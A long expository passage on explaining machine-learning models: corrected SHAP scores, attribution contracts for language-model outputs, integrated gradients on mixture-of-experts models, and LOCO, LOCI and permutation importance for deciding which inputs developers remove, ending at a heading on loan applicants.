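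A smaller repair is to explain whether the output equals 1, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, instead of explaining the output itself. The averages are then 1/2 with no known features, 1 with $x_1$, 1/2 with $x_2$ and 1 with both, so the ordinary Shapley formula gives 1/2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. This suggests that much of the trouble in the tree comes from the quantity explained. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé and colleagues tested the repair on all 112 possible inputs of six small decision trees. The standard SHAP program ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of them, and the modified program did so for none. However, the repair is not guaranteed to work. In the alarm example the output is already yes or no, so the repair changes nothing and the absence of heat keeps its score of −1/8.

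### What a guarantee leaves out

Sufficiency also has weaknesses, one of which is that it ignores the size of effects. Suppose a model computes $9x_1 + x_2$ from two features that are 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 1). The output is 10, and changing either feature changes it, so only the two features together are sufficient and each gets a corrected score of 1/2. The expectation-based scores are 4.5 and 0.5, which describe the model much better. Létoffé and colleagues consider it an advantage that corrected scores ignore the numerical values of other outputs, and it is an advantage for classes without a natural order. But when the output is a risk or a price, most users would want the information that these scores ignore.

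A tolerance, which treats outputs as equal if they are close enough, helps only partly, and readers can't interpret the score without knowing what the tolerance is. If a difference of up to 1 doesn't matter, $x_1$ alone becomes sufficient in this example and the scores become 1 and 0. A tolerance also changes the scores in the regression tree. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* sets it at 0.5, so under the paper's own rule an output of 3/2 counts as equal to 1. This makes $\{x_2\}$ sufficient too, and the corrected scores become 1/2 and 1/2. This was presumably an oversight, because the paper still lists $\{x_1\}$ as the only minimal sufficient set, and the 2026 version requires equal outputs.

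For classifiers, sufficiency usually guarantees only the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee the model's confidence. With the sufficient features fixed, a classifier could still go from nearly certain to barely decided. Corrected scores are also never negative, so they can't identify features that count against a prediction, such as the absence of heat in the alarm example.

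The other problem is that a guarantee over all inputs covers combinations that never occur, and a single one can break it. This happens with the model that reads only $x_1$ when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data. Over all four combinations, only $\{x_1\}$ is minimally sufficient for the input (1, 1), and the corrected scores are 1 and 0. If we allow only the combinations that occur, $x_2 = 1$ guarantees $x_1 = 1$ and hence the output, so $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are both sufficient and the scores are 1/2 and 1/2. We therefore have to choose again between being true to the model and being true to the data. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring constraints between features can also greatly increase the number of redundant sufficient sets. They propose comparing sets by their coverage, meaning the inputs that each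 set explains, and discarding the redundant ones.

### The cost of exact answers

To find one minimal sufficient set, the software starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a logic solver searches for an input that has the same values for the fixed features but gets a different output. If there is one, the software fixes the feature again. Otherwise, the feature stays free. For "accc", going from left to right produces the set {1, 4}, and going from right to left produces {1, 2}. A user who sees only one of these sets could wrongly conclude that the remaining letters don't matter.

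Formal feature attribution doesn't depend on the order in this way, but it requires all the minimal sufficient sets, and there can be very many. Computing even one set is intractable for most common models, according to *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, although fast methods exist for some, including decision trees. Changing the value function can also make Shapley scores harder to compute. For certain Boolean circuits, the expectation-based scores take polynomial time to compute, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard.

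Practical methods save time by weakening the guarantee. Some accept sets that preserve the prediction for most inputs instead of all, which gives smaller sets. Others, like nuSHAP, check only a sample. Boumazouza and colleagues replace the model near the input with a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined, and pass the forest to a solver. In their example, a neural network predicts the party of members of the US Congress from 16 votes, and the forest is about 92% accurate on inputs near the explained one. The solver's sufficient sets are exact for the forest, but the network's prediction may still change when every vote in the set stays the same.

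## A translated sentence and which of its words count as inputs

The models in the earlier examples take a fixed list of features and return one output. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each new token joins the input for the next step. If $x$ is the prompt and the generated text $y_{1:T}$ consists of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the probability of the text is a product with one factor per token:

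$$p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

The factor for a token $y_t$ depends on the prompt and on $y_{<t}$, the tokens generated before it. Every generated token is therefore an output at one step and an input at all later steps. Anyone who scores the inputs has to decide whether to include these tokens.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Words in both the prompt and the output help predict "noir". "Black" supplies the colour, "est" makes an adjective likely, and "chien" is masculine, which calls for "noir" rather than "noire". If all the preceding tokens can receive scores, most of the total goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt tokens can, "black" gets the highest score. Neither result is a mistake,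 but someone who wants to know where the colour came from needs the scores for the prompt.

### The five parts of an attribution contract

Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports scores for generated text should state five things, which together form an "attribution contract":

- The model score, meaning the number to explain. It could be a token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, or its logit, the raw value that the model converts into a probability.
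- What stays fixed. A fixed token keeps its actual value throughout, so it still affects the output but takes no part in the comparison with the baseline.
- The output to explain, such as one token or a whole passage.
- The generation process, for example from left to right.
- The eligible features, which are the ones that can receive a score.

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three main contracts.

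| Question | Model score | Fixed | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token: what helped to predict this token? | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | Nothing | Prompt and earlier generated tokens |
| Prompt-only: which prompt tokens explain this token, given the text so far? | $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ | $y_{<t}$ | Prompt |
| Whole-span: which prompt tokens explain the whole passage? | $\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x)$ | $y_{1:T}$ | Prompt |

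The model score for a whole span is the sum $\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, so "dog" gets credit for making "chien" more likely as well as for any effect on "noir". The next-token and prompt-only questions have the same formula, so a reader given only the formula could not tell which question the scores are for.

Fixing a token can also change the scores of the other tokens. Suppose the logit of "noir" is $x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 if the prompt contains "black" and $x_2$ is 1 if "Le chien est" comes before "noir". With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each of them 1/2. If $x_2$ is fixed at 1, the function becomes $x_1$ and "black" scores 1, because the baseline is now a text that has the French words but lacks "black", rather than a text with neither.

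The baseline also affects the scores but has no separate entry in the contract, so it is best treated as a sixth part.

Some language models don't write from left to right. A masked-diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. Suppose it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Nguyen again distinguishes three questions:

- What explains a partly filled-in text $z_t$, given the prompt and the earlier versions? The model score is $\log p(z_t \mid x, z_{>t})$, where higher numbers stand for earlier versions.
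- Which round settled on Paris instead of another capital? An analyst can disturb one round and measure the change in $\log p(y \mid x)$. The eligible features are rounds, so deleting words from the prompt can't test the answer.
- Which words of the prompt explain "Paris"? The model score is $\log p(y \mid x)$.

### Scores from a question-answering model

Nguyen measured how much the choices matter by having OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, answer 120 questions from a public dataset in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit of each generated token. The baseline replaced the numbers representing each token with zeros.

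Under the next-token contract, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, and the system prompt, which contains general instructions, 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the structure of the conversation, much of it to the marker at the beginning. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating such scores as explanations of the prompt's influence, for example by concluding that the prompt didn't matter because the generated tokens received a high share.

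The percentages may be distorted. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) found that Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave too much credit to early tokens in another model. Near that baseline, the input is almost empty, and the gradients are large and concentrated on the first positions. In one example, this obscured the word "Columbia", which the plain gradient had highlighted as a reason for predicting "liberal". Generated tokens come last, so if OLMoE has the same problem, their 29% share is more likely to be too low than too high. The share probably also depends on the length of the answer, since the first generated token has no earlier generated tokens to share credit with.

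Fixing the generated tokens also changed how the prompt tokens ranked against each other. The rank correlation between the two sets of prompt scores was 0.63, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56% on average.

The choice of model score mattered about as much. Rankings for the logit had a correlation of 0.57 with those for the log-probability and 0.62 with those for the probability. The correlation between probability and log-probability was only 0.47, which is surprising because the two always rise and fall together. Plain gradients would rank the tokens identically for both, since

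$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$$

and $p$ is the same for every token of a given input. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path on which $p$ changes, so scores for the probability give more weight to the parts of the path where the model already considers the word likely.

Liu and colleagues explain the logit of one word, the whole distribution over possible next words, or the model's confidence. They recommend the whole distribution for translation, where several wordings may be acceptable and a score for just one would be arbitrary. In their word-for-word examples, each translated word depends mainly on its counterpart in the original sentence, so the most important inputs for predicting the next word aren't always the words already generated.

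### Jumps between experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so some of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. As Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the router may switch experts, which can make the output jump. Gradients don't capture these jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below $x = 1/2$ and 1 from there on rises by 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, but its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so Integrated Gradients gives a score of 0 and completeness fails.

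Nguyen measured the size of the failure as

$$\frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - (f_t(x) - f_t(x_0))\big|}{\sum_t \big|f_t(x) - f_t(x_0)\big|}$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is the score of input token $i$ for generated token $t$, $f_t$ is that generated token's logit and $x_0$ is the baseline. Over 60 questions, the median was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so a finer calculation did not reliably help. When the router had to keep the experts it had chosen for the real input, the median fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Switching between experts therefore seems to cause most of the failure. The price of the repair is that the scores now describe a model that can't switch.

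Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot tests. In Steerling-8B, a masked-diffusion model that fixes the order in which it fills in blanks during generation, the error fell from 26% with 128 steps to 18% with 256. Nguyen works at Guide Labs and co-wrote the Steerling-8B paper. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the router experiment.

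The rankings were still informative even though the scores failed completeness. For 91% of the generated tokens, deleting tokens in order of their scores lowered the logit faster than deleting them in random order. In the reverse test, which restores tokens one by one, the scores beat random order for 78%. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with the advantage over random order (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). Random order is a weak baseline, but these results are a good reason not to reject a ranking just because its scores fail completeness.

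It is also possible to make the scores add up by construction. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, take a stored response $y$ and replace selected prompt tokens with an end-of-text marker. They then divide the change in the response's log-probability among those tokens:

$$\Delta F = \log p(y \mid x_1) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $x_1$ is the original prompt and $x_0$ is the altered one. The method, DeltaTrace, runs the model on both and replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs, so the scores add up exactly to the difference in output even where the function jumps or curves. This states a whole-span question unusually completely, including the baseline. In deletion tests of seven methods on 13 tasks, DeltaTrace had the best average result on ten. Exact addition still doesn't determine the scores. When two quantities in a product both change, DeltaTrace splits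 their joint effect equally, but an unequal split would add up too.

### A wrong detail in a summary

Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a name that the document doesn't contain. In Nguyen's account, a practitioner runs an attribution method on the wrong name, counting both the document and the summary so far as inputs. The words just before the name get most of the score, and the document gets little. The practitioner concludes that the document played no part and that the model made up the name from its own earlier words.

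This conclusion doesn't follow, because the scores measure how the document and the summary so far both affect the next token. A phrase such as "according to its director" makes a name likely whether or not the name is correct. To find which parts of the document contributed to the error, the practitioner should hold the summary constant up to the wrong name and score only the document. If an ambiguous sentence gets a high score, the practitioner could rewrite it and see whether the error disappears. A practitioner using the next-token scores would instead have reason to change how the model generates text.

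Prompt-only scores can mislead too, because some part of the document will always rank first, even if the model invented the name. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces errors through long conversations, separates mistakes based on outdated information from inventions, which have no source in the conversation. When a mistake does have a source, explaining the wrong words leads to the outdated information but usually misses the later correction that the model ignored. An analyst can find the correction by replacing the wrong words with the right ones and explaining those.

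Research on machine translation gives some support to the practitioner's reasoning. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports that even a short random beginning can make a model hallucinate. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), researchers caused hallucinations by disturbing the beginning of a translation, and the model then largely ignored the source sentence. *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2024) found that hallucinated words relied more on the translation so far than on the source, and that changing how the model generates text to reduce this reliance could help.

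But *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) examined hallucinations that models produced on their own after small changes to the source sentence. The source's share was slightly higher for these hallucinations than for the original translations, so a low share is not a reliable sign of hallucination.

The type of word may matter more than the overall share. According to *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), words such as "the" and "which" normally depend on the sentence so far, while words with more content also depend on distant text. Hallucinated words depend on the sentence so far, as "the" and "which" do. *TPA* (2025) splits the probability of each token among seven sources to detect hallucinations. It found that hallucinations are more likely when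 retrieved documents contribute little to the nouns. Next-token scores can therefore help detect an error, though they don't show which passage of a document to correct.

### Influence that passes through generated words

Scoring only the prompt can understate the importance of some of its words when a model reasons in several steps. Suppose a prompt says that Tom has three boxes of four pens and gives away two pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". The final answer depends on the number of boxes mainly through the 12. If the 12 stays fixed, the words about the boxes may get a score near zero.

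Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, call such explanations incomplete. Their method, CAGE, scores the direct influence of every token on every later one, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to 1. It then adds up the influence along all paths:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

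where $A_{ij}$ is the direct influence of token $j$ on token $i$. Say the answer owes 0.8 to the intermediate step and 0.2 to the sentence about giving pens away, and the intermediate step owes 0.9 to the boxes and 0.1 to the other sentence. The direct scores for the answer are 0 for the boxes and 0.2 for the pens given away. With all paths, they are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct scores in 80 deletion tests, using five underlying attribution methods, and CAGE did better in every test. The average improvement was 16% on maths problems and 11% on the other two datasets. CAGE can't show that a word counted against an answer, because it discards negative scores.

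*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images. In one example, the relevant evidence is an officer's cap. Among 176 patches of the image, the cap ranks 164th by direct influence, 51st when the method follows only the strongest path through the generated words, and 2nd when it counts all paths. This is a single, presumably favourable example, but it shows how much the ranking can depend on how the method treats generated words.

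CAGE reports scores only for the prompt. Its generated tokens pass their credit back, so they are neither fixed nor eligible. Nguyen is therefore not quite accurate in treating them as eligible and concluding that CAGE answers a different question from the prompt-only methods. The contract can accommodate such tokens only if its entry for the generation process specifies that they pass credit back. Other disputes are purely about calculation. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) argue that linear approximations miss important effects in language models, and Nguyen treats this as a disagreement about how to answer a given question.

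All these methods keep the generated text unchanged. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects within one text from effects on the range of texts a model might produce. Wei and colleagues study the first kind by removing one part of the text at a time and measuring how the log-probabilities of later parts change. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues consider a single text inadequate for causal claims and have the model write the rest again many times. In the translation, replacing "black" with "white" and keeping the French words would show that "noir" becomes less likely. Letting the model continue would show whether it writes "blanc". Macar and colleagues are right that predicting what a model would have done requires new text, but a user who wants to understand the words on the screen can learn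 something from the fixed text.

### Single words or whole sentences

An analyst also has to decide how large each eligible feature should be. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. One language model answered both questions in each pair. A second model, the judge, was given one of those answers, with or without an explanation of it, and predicted the other.

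Naming the highest-scoring sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the highest-scoring word changed it by between −1.1 and +0.6 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning raised it most, by 18 to 24 points. The judge was a language model, so people might benefit differently. A sentence also contains more information than a word, so the result doesn't mean the word scores were wrong. But a reader who learns only that "black" scored highest may still be unable to predict how the model would translate the next sentence.

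## Developers deciding which inputs to remove

Developers have to collect, store and check every input to a model, so they like to remove the ones they don't need. The developer in the example from Haufe and colleagues would drop only features the model doesn't use, but a model can use a feature without needing it. If two features are always equal, a model that averages them uses both, although either one would be enough.

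A developer who asks whether a feature is used may mean any of four things:

- Does the function $f$ depend on the feature mathematically?
- Would the present model get worse if someone scrambled the feature's values?
- Would a retrained model get worse without the feature?
- Does the feature carry information about the target by itself?

### Four answers for two identical features

Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement, with mean 0 and variance 1, in two columns, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and the target $Y$ equals that measurement. The developers have trained the model $f(x) = x_1$, which predicts $Y$ perfectly.

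A function depends on a feature if changing only that feature can change the output. We can tell from the formula alone that the function depends on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$.

The other questions concern prediction error, here the squared error. Permutation importance shuffles one feature among the records and measures how much the error of the unchanged model rises:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = E\big[(Y - f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

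Here $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. Leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO, compares the model with a new one, $f_{-j}$, which the developers train without the feature:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = E\big[(Y - f_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

For the last question, the developers can train a model $f_j$ on one feature only and compare it with always predicting the mean. This gives leave-one-covariate-in importance, or LOCI:

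$$\mathrm{LOCI}_j = E\big[(Y - E[Y])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f_j(X_j))^2\big]$$

| Quantity | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Functional dependence | Yes | No |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 |
| LOCI | 1 | 1 |

Shuffling $X_1$ makes the prediction independent of the target. Each has variance 1, so the squared error rises from 0 to 2. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. Shuffling gives a larger error because the model still computes its prediction from the wrong values. A developer worried about a faulty sensor needs the figure of 2, but it overstates how much removing the input would increase the error, even if the input had no duplicate.

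The developers can delete $X_2$ immediately. If they delete $X_1$, they have to retrain, but the new model will be just as good. If they had trained $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ instead, the function would depend on both features, and each would have a permutation importance of 1/2. The LOCO and LOCI scores would be the same as before.

A feature can also affect every output and still have a permutation importance of zero. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model $f(x) = x_1$ whose only input is independent of the target. If both have variance 1, the error is 2 whether or not the input's values are shuffled. Retraining without the feature lowers the error to 1, so its LOCO score is −1. Models that have overfitted to noise show milder versions of this pattern, and they improve when the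 feature is removed.

### What the scores imply about the data

Ewald and colleagues also describe a data scientist who trains a model to predict daily bike rentals. Permutation importance and LOCO agree on four of the six most important features but rank them differently. Both rankings may be right, because the two scores test different relations between a feature and the target. LOCO tests for conditional association, meaning that a feature adds information once all the other features are known. A third score, LOCI, tests for marginal association, meaning that a feature is informative by itself. Permutation importance can also reveal this, but only under assumptions that real data seldom satisfy.

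| Result | Conclusion | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance ≠ 0 | $X_j \not\perp Y$ | $X_j \perp X_{-j} \mid Y$ |
| Permutation importance = 0 | $X_j \perp Y$ | $X_j \perp X_{-j} \mid Y$ and $X_j \perp X_{-j}$; best model for cross-entropy |
| LOCO ≠ 0 | $X_j \not\perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Best models for squared error or cross-entropy |
| LOCO = 0 | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Best models for cross-entropy |
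| LOCI ≠ 0 | $X_j \not\perp Y$ | Best model for squared error or cross-entropy |
| LOCI = 0 | $X_j \perp Y$ | Best model for cross-entropy |

A LOCO score of zero for squared error shows only that the feature doesn't shift the expected target once the others are known, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) points out. This is because squared error judges only a single predicted value, and the best such value is the mean. Cross-entropy judges all the probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes. For example, delivery times might be much less predictable at some hours of the day, even if their average stays the same. A developer who wants to forecast a range of delivery times should keep the hour of day as a feature despite its score of zero.

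Permutation importance can give an uninformative feature a high score when its assumptions fail. Ewald and colleagues give an example with two identical features that are both independent of the target, and the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. The model always outputs 0, which is the best possible prediction if the target has mean 0 and variance 1. Shuffling $X_1$ raises the error from 1 to 3, so $X_1$ gets a score of 2, the same as the perfect predictor in the first example.

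Something similar happened in their simulation with 10,000 records and five features, where $X_2$ was almost a copy of $X_1$ and neither had anything to do with the target. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variance, but it contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$. This term is close to zero on unshuffled records, but shuffling $X_1$ makes it add about 0.26 to a squared error that was about 0.01. A developer who relied on permutation importance would keep both features, although a model retrained without them would be just as accurate.

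Conditional permutation importance avoids such unrealistic inputs by replacing a feature with a random value that fits the record's other features. In the first example, the replacement for $X_1$ has to equal $X_2$, so nothing changes and $X_1$ scores zero. According to Ewald and colleagues, a nonzero score then implies conditional association even if the model is poor. One way to create the replacements, described in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), is to predict the feature from the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. The developers don't have to retrain the main model, but they need a model of each feature. For squared error and the best possible model, the rise in error is exactly twice the LOCO score, because the random replacement's own variation adds to the error from the lost information.

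LOCI alone is a poor guide to pruning. In the earlier example where the target is the product of two features, both have a LOCI score of zero, but a developer who dropped them would lose all ability to predict the target. A suppressor variable also has a LOCI score of zero, but a positive LOCO score. *xplainfi* (2026), which presents software for computing many of these scores, warns that the results depend on how the software removes a feature and on which correlated features remain. It adds that a nonzero score does not imply a causal effect.

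### Removing several inputs

A table of LOCO scores describes removals one at a time. In the first example both features score zero, but removing both raises the error from 0 to 1. The developers could remove one feature, retrain the model and compute the scores again. They could also score a whole set of features $S$ by retraining without all of them:

$$E\big[(Y - f_{-S}(X_{-S}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

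*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) quotes a data scientist who wondered whether five features might work as well as the current 60. Testing one set of five takes a single training run, but finding the best set by trying every combination would take about 5.5 million runs. Developers therefore have to rely on shortcuts, which can give misleading results when features are correlated.

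When a score is small, the developer also has to judge how much accuracy matters. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, $X_4$ directly affects the target and $X_3$ is nearly the same as $X_4$. Their equations imply that leaving out $X_4$ raises the lowest achievable squared error from 0.01 to 0.03. The target's variance is about 3, so the model would still explain 99% of it. Many developers would accept this loss of accuracy to save the cost of a sensor.

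### Importance as a property of a population

A LOCO score depends on the training procedure as well as the data. If the learning algorithm is too simple to exploit a feature, removing the feature costs nothing, even though a better algorithm would need it. Williamson and colleagues avoid this in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) by comparing the best possible prediction functions:

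$$\psi_S = V(f^*, P) - V(f^*_{-S}, P)$$

$P$ is the population that the records come from, and $V$ is a measure of predictive performance, such as accuracy or the share of variance explained. $f^*$ is the function with the highest $V$, and $f^*_{-S}$ is the best function that doesn't use the features in $S$. The importance $\psi_S$ is a property of the population, so analysts can estimate it from a sample and attach a confidence interval. For the two identical features, with $V$ as the share of variance explained, $\psi_S$ is 0 for either feature alone and 1 for the pair.

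*Nonparametric Assessment of Variable Selection and Ranking Algorithms* (2023) uses the same framework to judge how well an algorithm selects features. The related *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (2020) combines the best achievable performance of different feature sets into population Shapley values. These would give each of the two identical features a score of 1/2.

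Analysts still have to train models to estimate these quantities, and overly simple models can give misleading estimates. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) lists conditions for valid confidence intervals, one of which is that the estimated functions approach the best ones faster than $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of records. This means that sixteen times as much data must cut the estimation error by more than half.

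Developers care most about whether a feature's importance is zero, which is also the hardest value to test. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* explains that the influence function, from which analysts usually derive standard errors, vanishes when the true importance is zero. One remedy is to estimate performance with and without the feature on separate halves of the data, but this makes each estimate less precise. A test that fails to find any importance doesn't prove that removal is harmless, so a developer should check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is small enough to accept.

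For developers deciding which inputs to remove from a product, LOCO scores from the actual training procedure, measured on new records, seem more relevant than the population quantity. The developers will deploy a particular algorithm trained on a limited number of records, and that algorithm may do no better with a feature that an ideal algorithm could use. The population quantity is more useful for deciding whether to keep collecting the data at all.

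### Scores for a model and scores for a phenomenon

Catav and colleagues similarly distinguish "model" scenarios from "natural" ones. In a model scenario, an engineer cares only about the features the model uses. In a natural scenario, a scientist is studying a disease, and two genes that always have the same activity should be equally important to them, even if the model uses only one.

Their score for the scientist, Marginal Contribution Feature Importance (MCI), is a feature's largest gain over any set of other features:

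$$\mathrm{MCI}_j = \max_{S}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the predictive power of the features in $S$. Catav and colleagues derive the score from three axioms:

- A feature's score is at least as large as its gain over all the other features together.
- Removing other features from the dataset never raises its score.
- The score is the smallest one that satisfies the other two axioms.

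In outline, the proof removes all features except $j$ and those in an arbitrary set $S$. In this smaller dataset, the score of $j$ must be at least its gain over $S$. Its score in the full dataset must be at least as large as its score in the smaller one. This holds for every $S$, so the score can't be lower than the largest gain, and the last axiom rules out anything higher.

When importance is measured by reduction in squared error, each of the two identical features has an MCI of 1, a Shapley value of 1/2 and a LOCO score of 0. MCI suits a scientist who doesn't want to overlook either gene. A developer could not use it to decide which features to remove, because twelve identical columns would each score 1 even though eleven of them are redundant.

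We might still hope for a score that works for both purposes when the model is perfect. Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, prove that this is impossible if the score has to meet three requirements:

- If a model predicts the data perfectly, every feature has the same score for the model as for the data.
- A feature that the model ignores has a score of zero for that model.
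- If a set of features has any predictive value, at least one of them has a nonzero score.

The proof uses two identical features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that determine the target, and two perfect models that each read only one of them. The model that reads $X_1$ ignores $X_2$, so $X_2$ must score zero for that model and hence for the data. By the same reasoning applied to the other model, $X_1$ must also score zero for the data. But together the features predict the target perfectly, so at least one should have a nonzero score.

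The requirement that a perfect model and the data have the same feature-importance scores is surely the one to give up, because a developer about to delete a column needs to know which of the two models is running.

Harel and colleagues found another conflict, between local and global scores. They require the global value of each feature set to be the average of its local values, and the global score of each feature to be the average of its local scores. The MCI violates this in an example with two inputs:

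| Known features | Value for input A | Value for input B | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

For input A, $x_1$ adds 1 if $x_2$ is already known and nothing otherwise. For input B, $x_1$ adds 1 only if $x_2$ is not yet known. MCI takes the largest gain, so the MCI of $x_1$ is 1 for each input but only 0.5 when we compute it from the values averaged over both inputs. Shapley values don't have this problem because they average the gains.

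### What developers do with the scores

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about thirty people on how their organisations used explanations of single predictions. Feature importance was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The main users were machine-learning engineers, who checked whether the most important features made sense. The researchers also interviewed another twenty or so data scientists who didn't yet use such tools. They hoped explanations would help them drop redundant features, and one who worked with 60 features also asked how to assign importance when features are correlated. Shapley values for single predictions don't show whether a retrained model would still perform well without a feature.

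Developers often turn these local scores into a global ranking. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, and all of them ranked features by the mean absolute value of their local scores, the default in the SHAP software:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\phi_j(x^{(i)})\big|$$

This is a fifth quantity. For the model $f(x) = x_1$, if the two identical features are normally distributed, they score 0.80 and 0 with the marginal value function and 0.40 each with the conditional one. The formula doesn't use the recorded target, so in the example where the only input is independent of the target, that input also scores 0.80, although the model would be better without it.

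One of the ten called such rankings "somewhat arbitrary" but still found them useful for checking whether a model relied on reasonable features. This is a fair defence, because the check concerns the model function. Several developers knew that the average can hide rare features with large effects, and the interviews also revealed a need for ways to handle correlated features and combine related ones. In a second study, Okeson and colleagues showed seven developers rankings based on several summaries. The developers became less certain that they understood the model, which was probably appropriate, but they worried about how long comparing the rankings would take.

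In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well data scientists using such tools notice problems. They gave 11 data scientists an altered dataset on income, a trained model, and either SHAP or a generalised additive model with plots of its curves. The data included a person's education twice, as a category and as a number, which can spread the importance over two features and make each look weaker. Only three of the 11 noticed this duplication. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six planted issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

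Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, all of whom had access to a tutorial. Only 1.9% accurately described the score on the axis of the global importance plot, and another 1.9% were partly right. About 48% repeated the axis title, and another 48% misunderstood the plot, often mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the recorded labels.

About half of the participants saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. Anyone who pruned the model using these plots would have removed the wrong inputs. The participants who saw them were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. People with more experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment. The participants couldn't run their own tests,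 so the survey may understate what they would notice at work, but this limitation does less to explain their failure to say what the score meant.

More recent evidence suggests that people still choose a method largely for convenience. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, used by 71%, but its 24 mentions were spread over 16 methods. Ease of implementation or good documentation was cited as a reason for choosing a method by 53%, popularity by 47% and rigorous research backing by only 29%. In addition, 44% listed not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation as a difficulty.

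Participants could name more than one goal for their project. 59% wanted to understand patterns in the data and 53% wanted to debug the model, so at least four of the 34 wanted both. Earlier research cited in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, similarly found that even among engineers, the explanation someone needs depends on their background and task.

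About three quarters of participants in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues said explanations had helped at least moderately. People with good experiences may have been more willing to take part, and the survey did not measure whether the resulting decisions were right. Developers who want to remove inputs can check that decision themselves by retraining the model without those inputs and testing it on new records.

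## Loan applicants asking what to change

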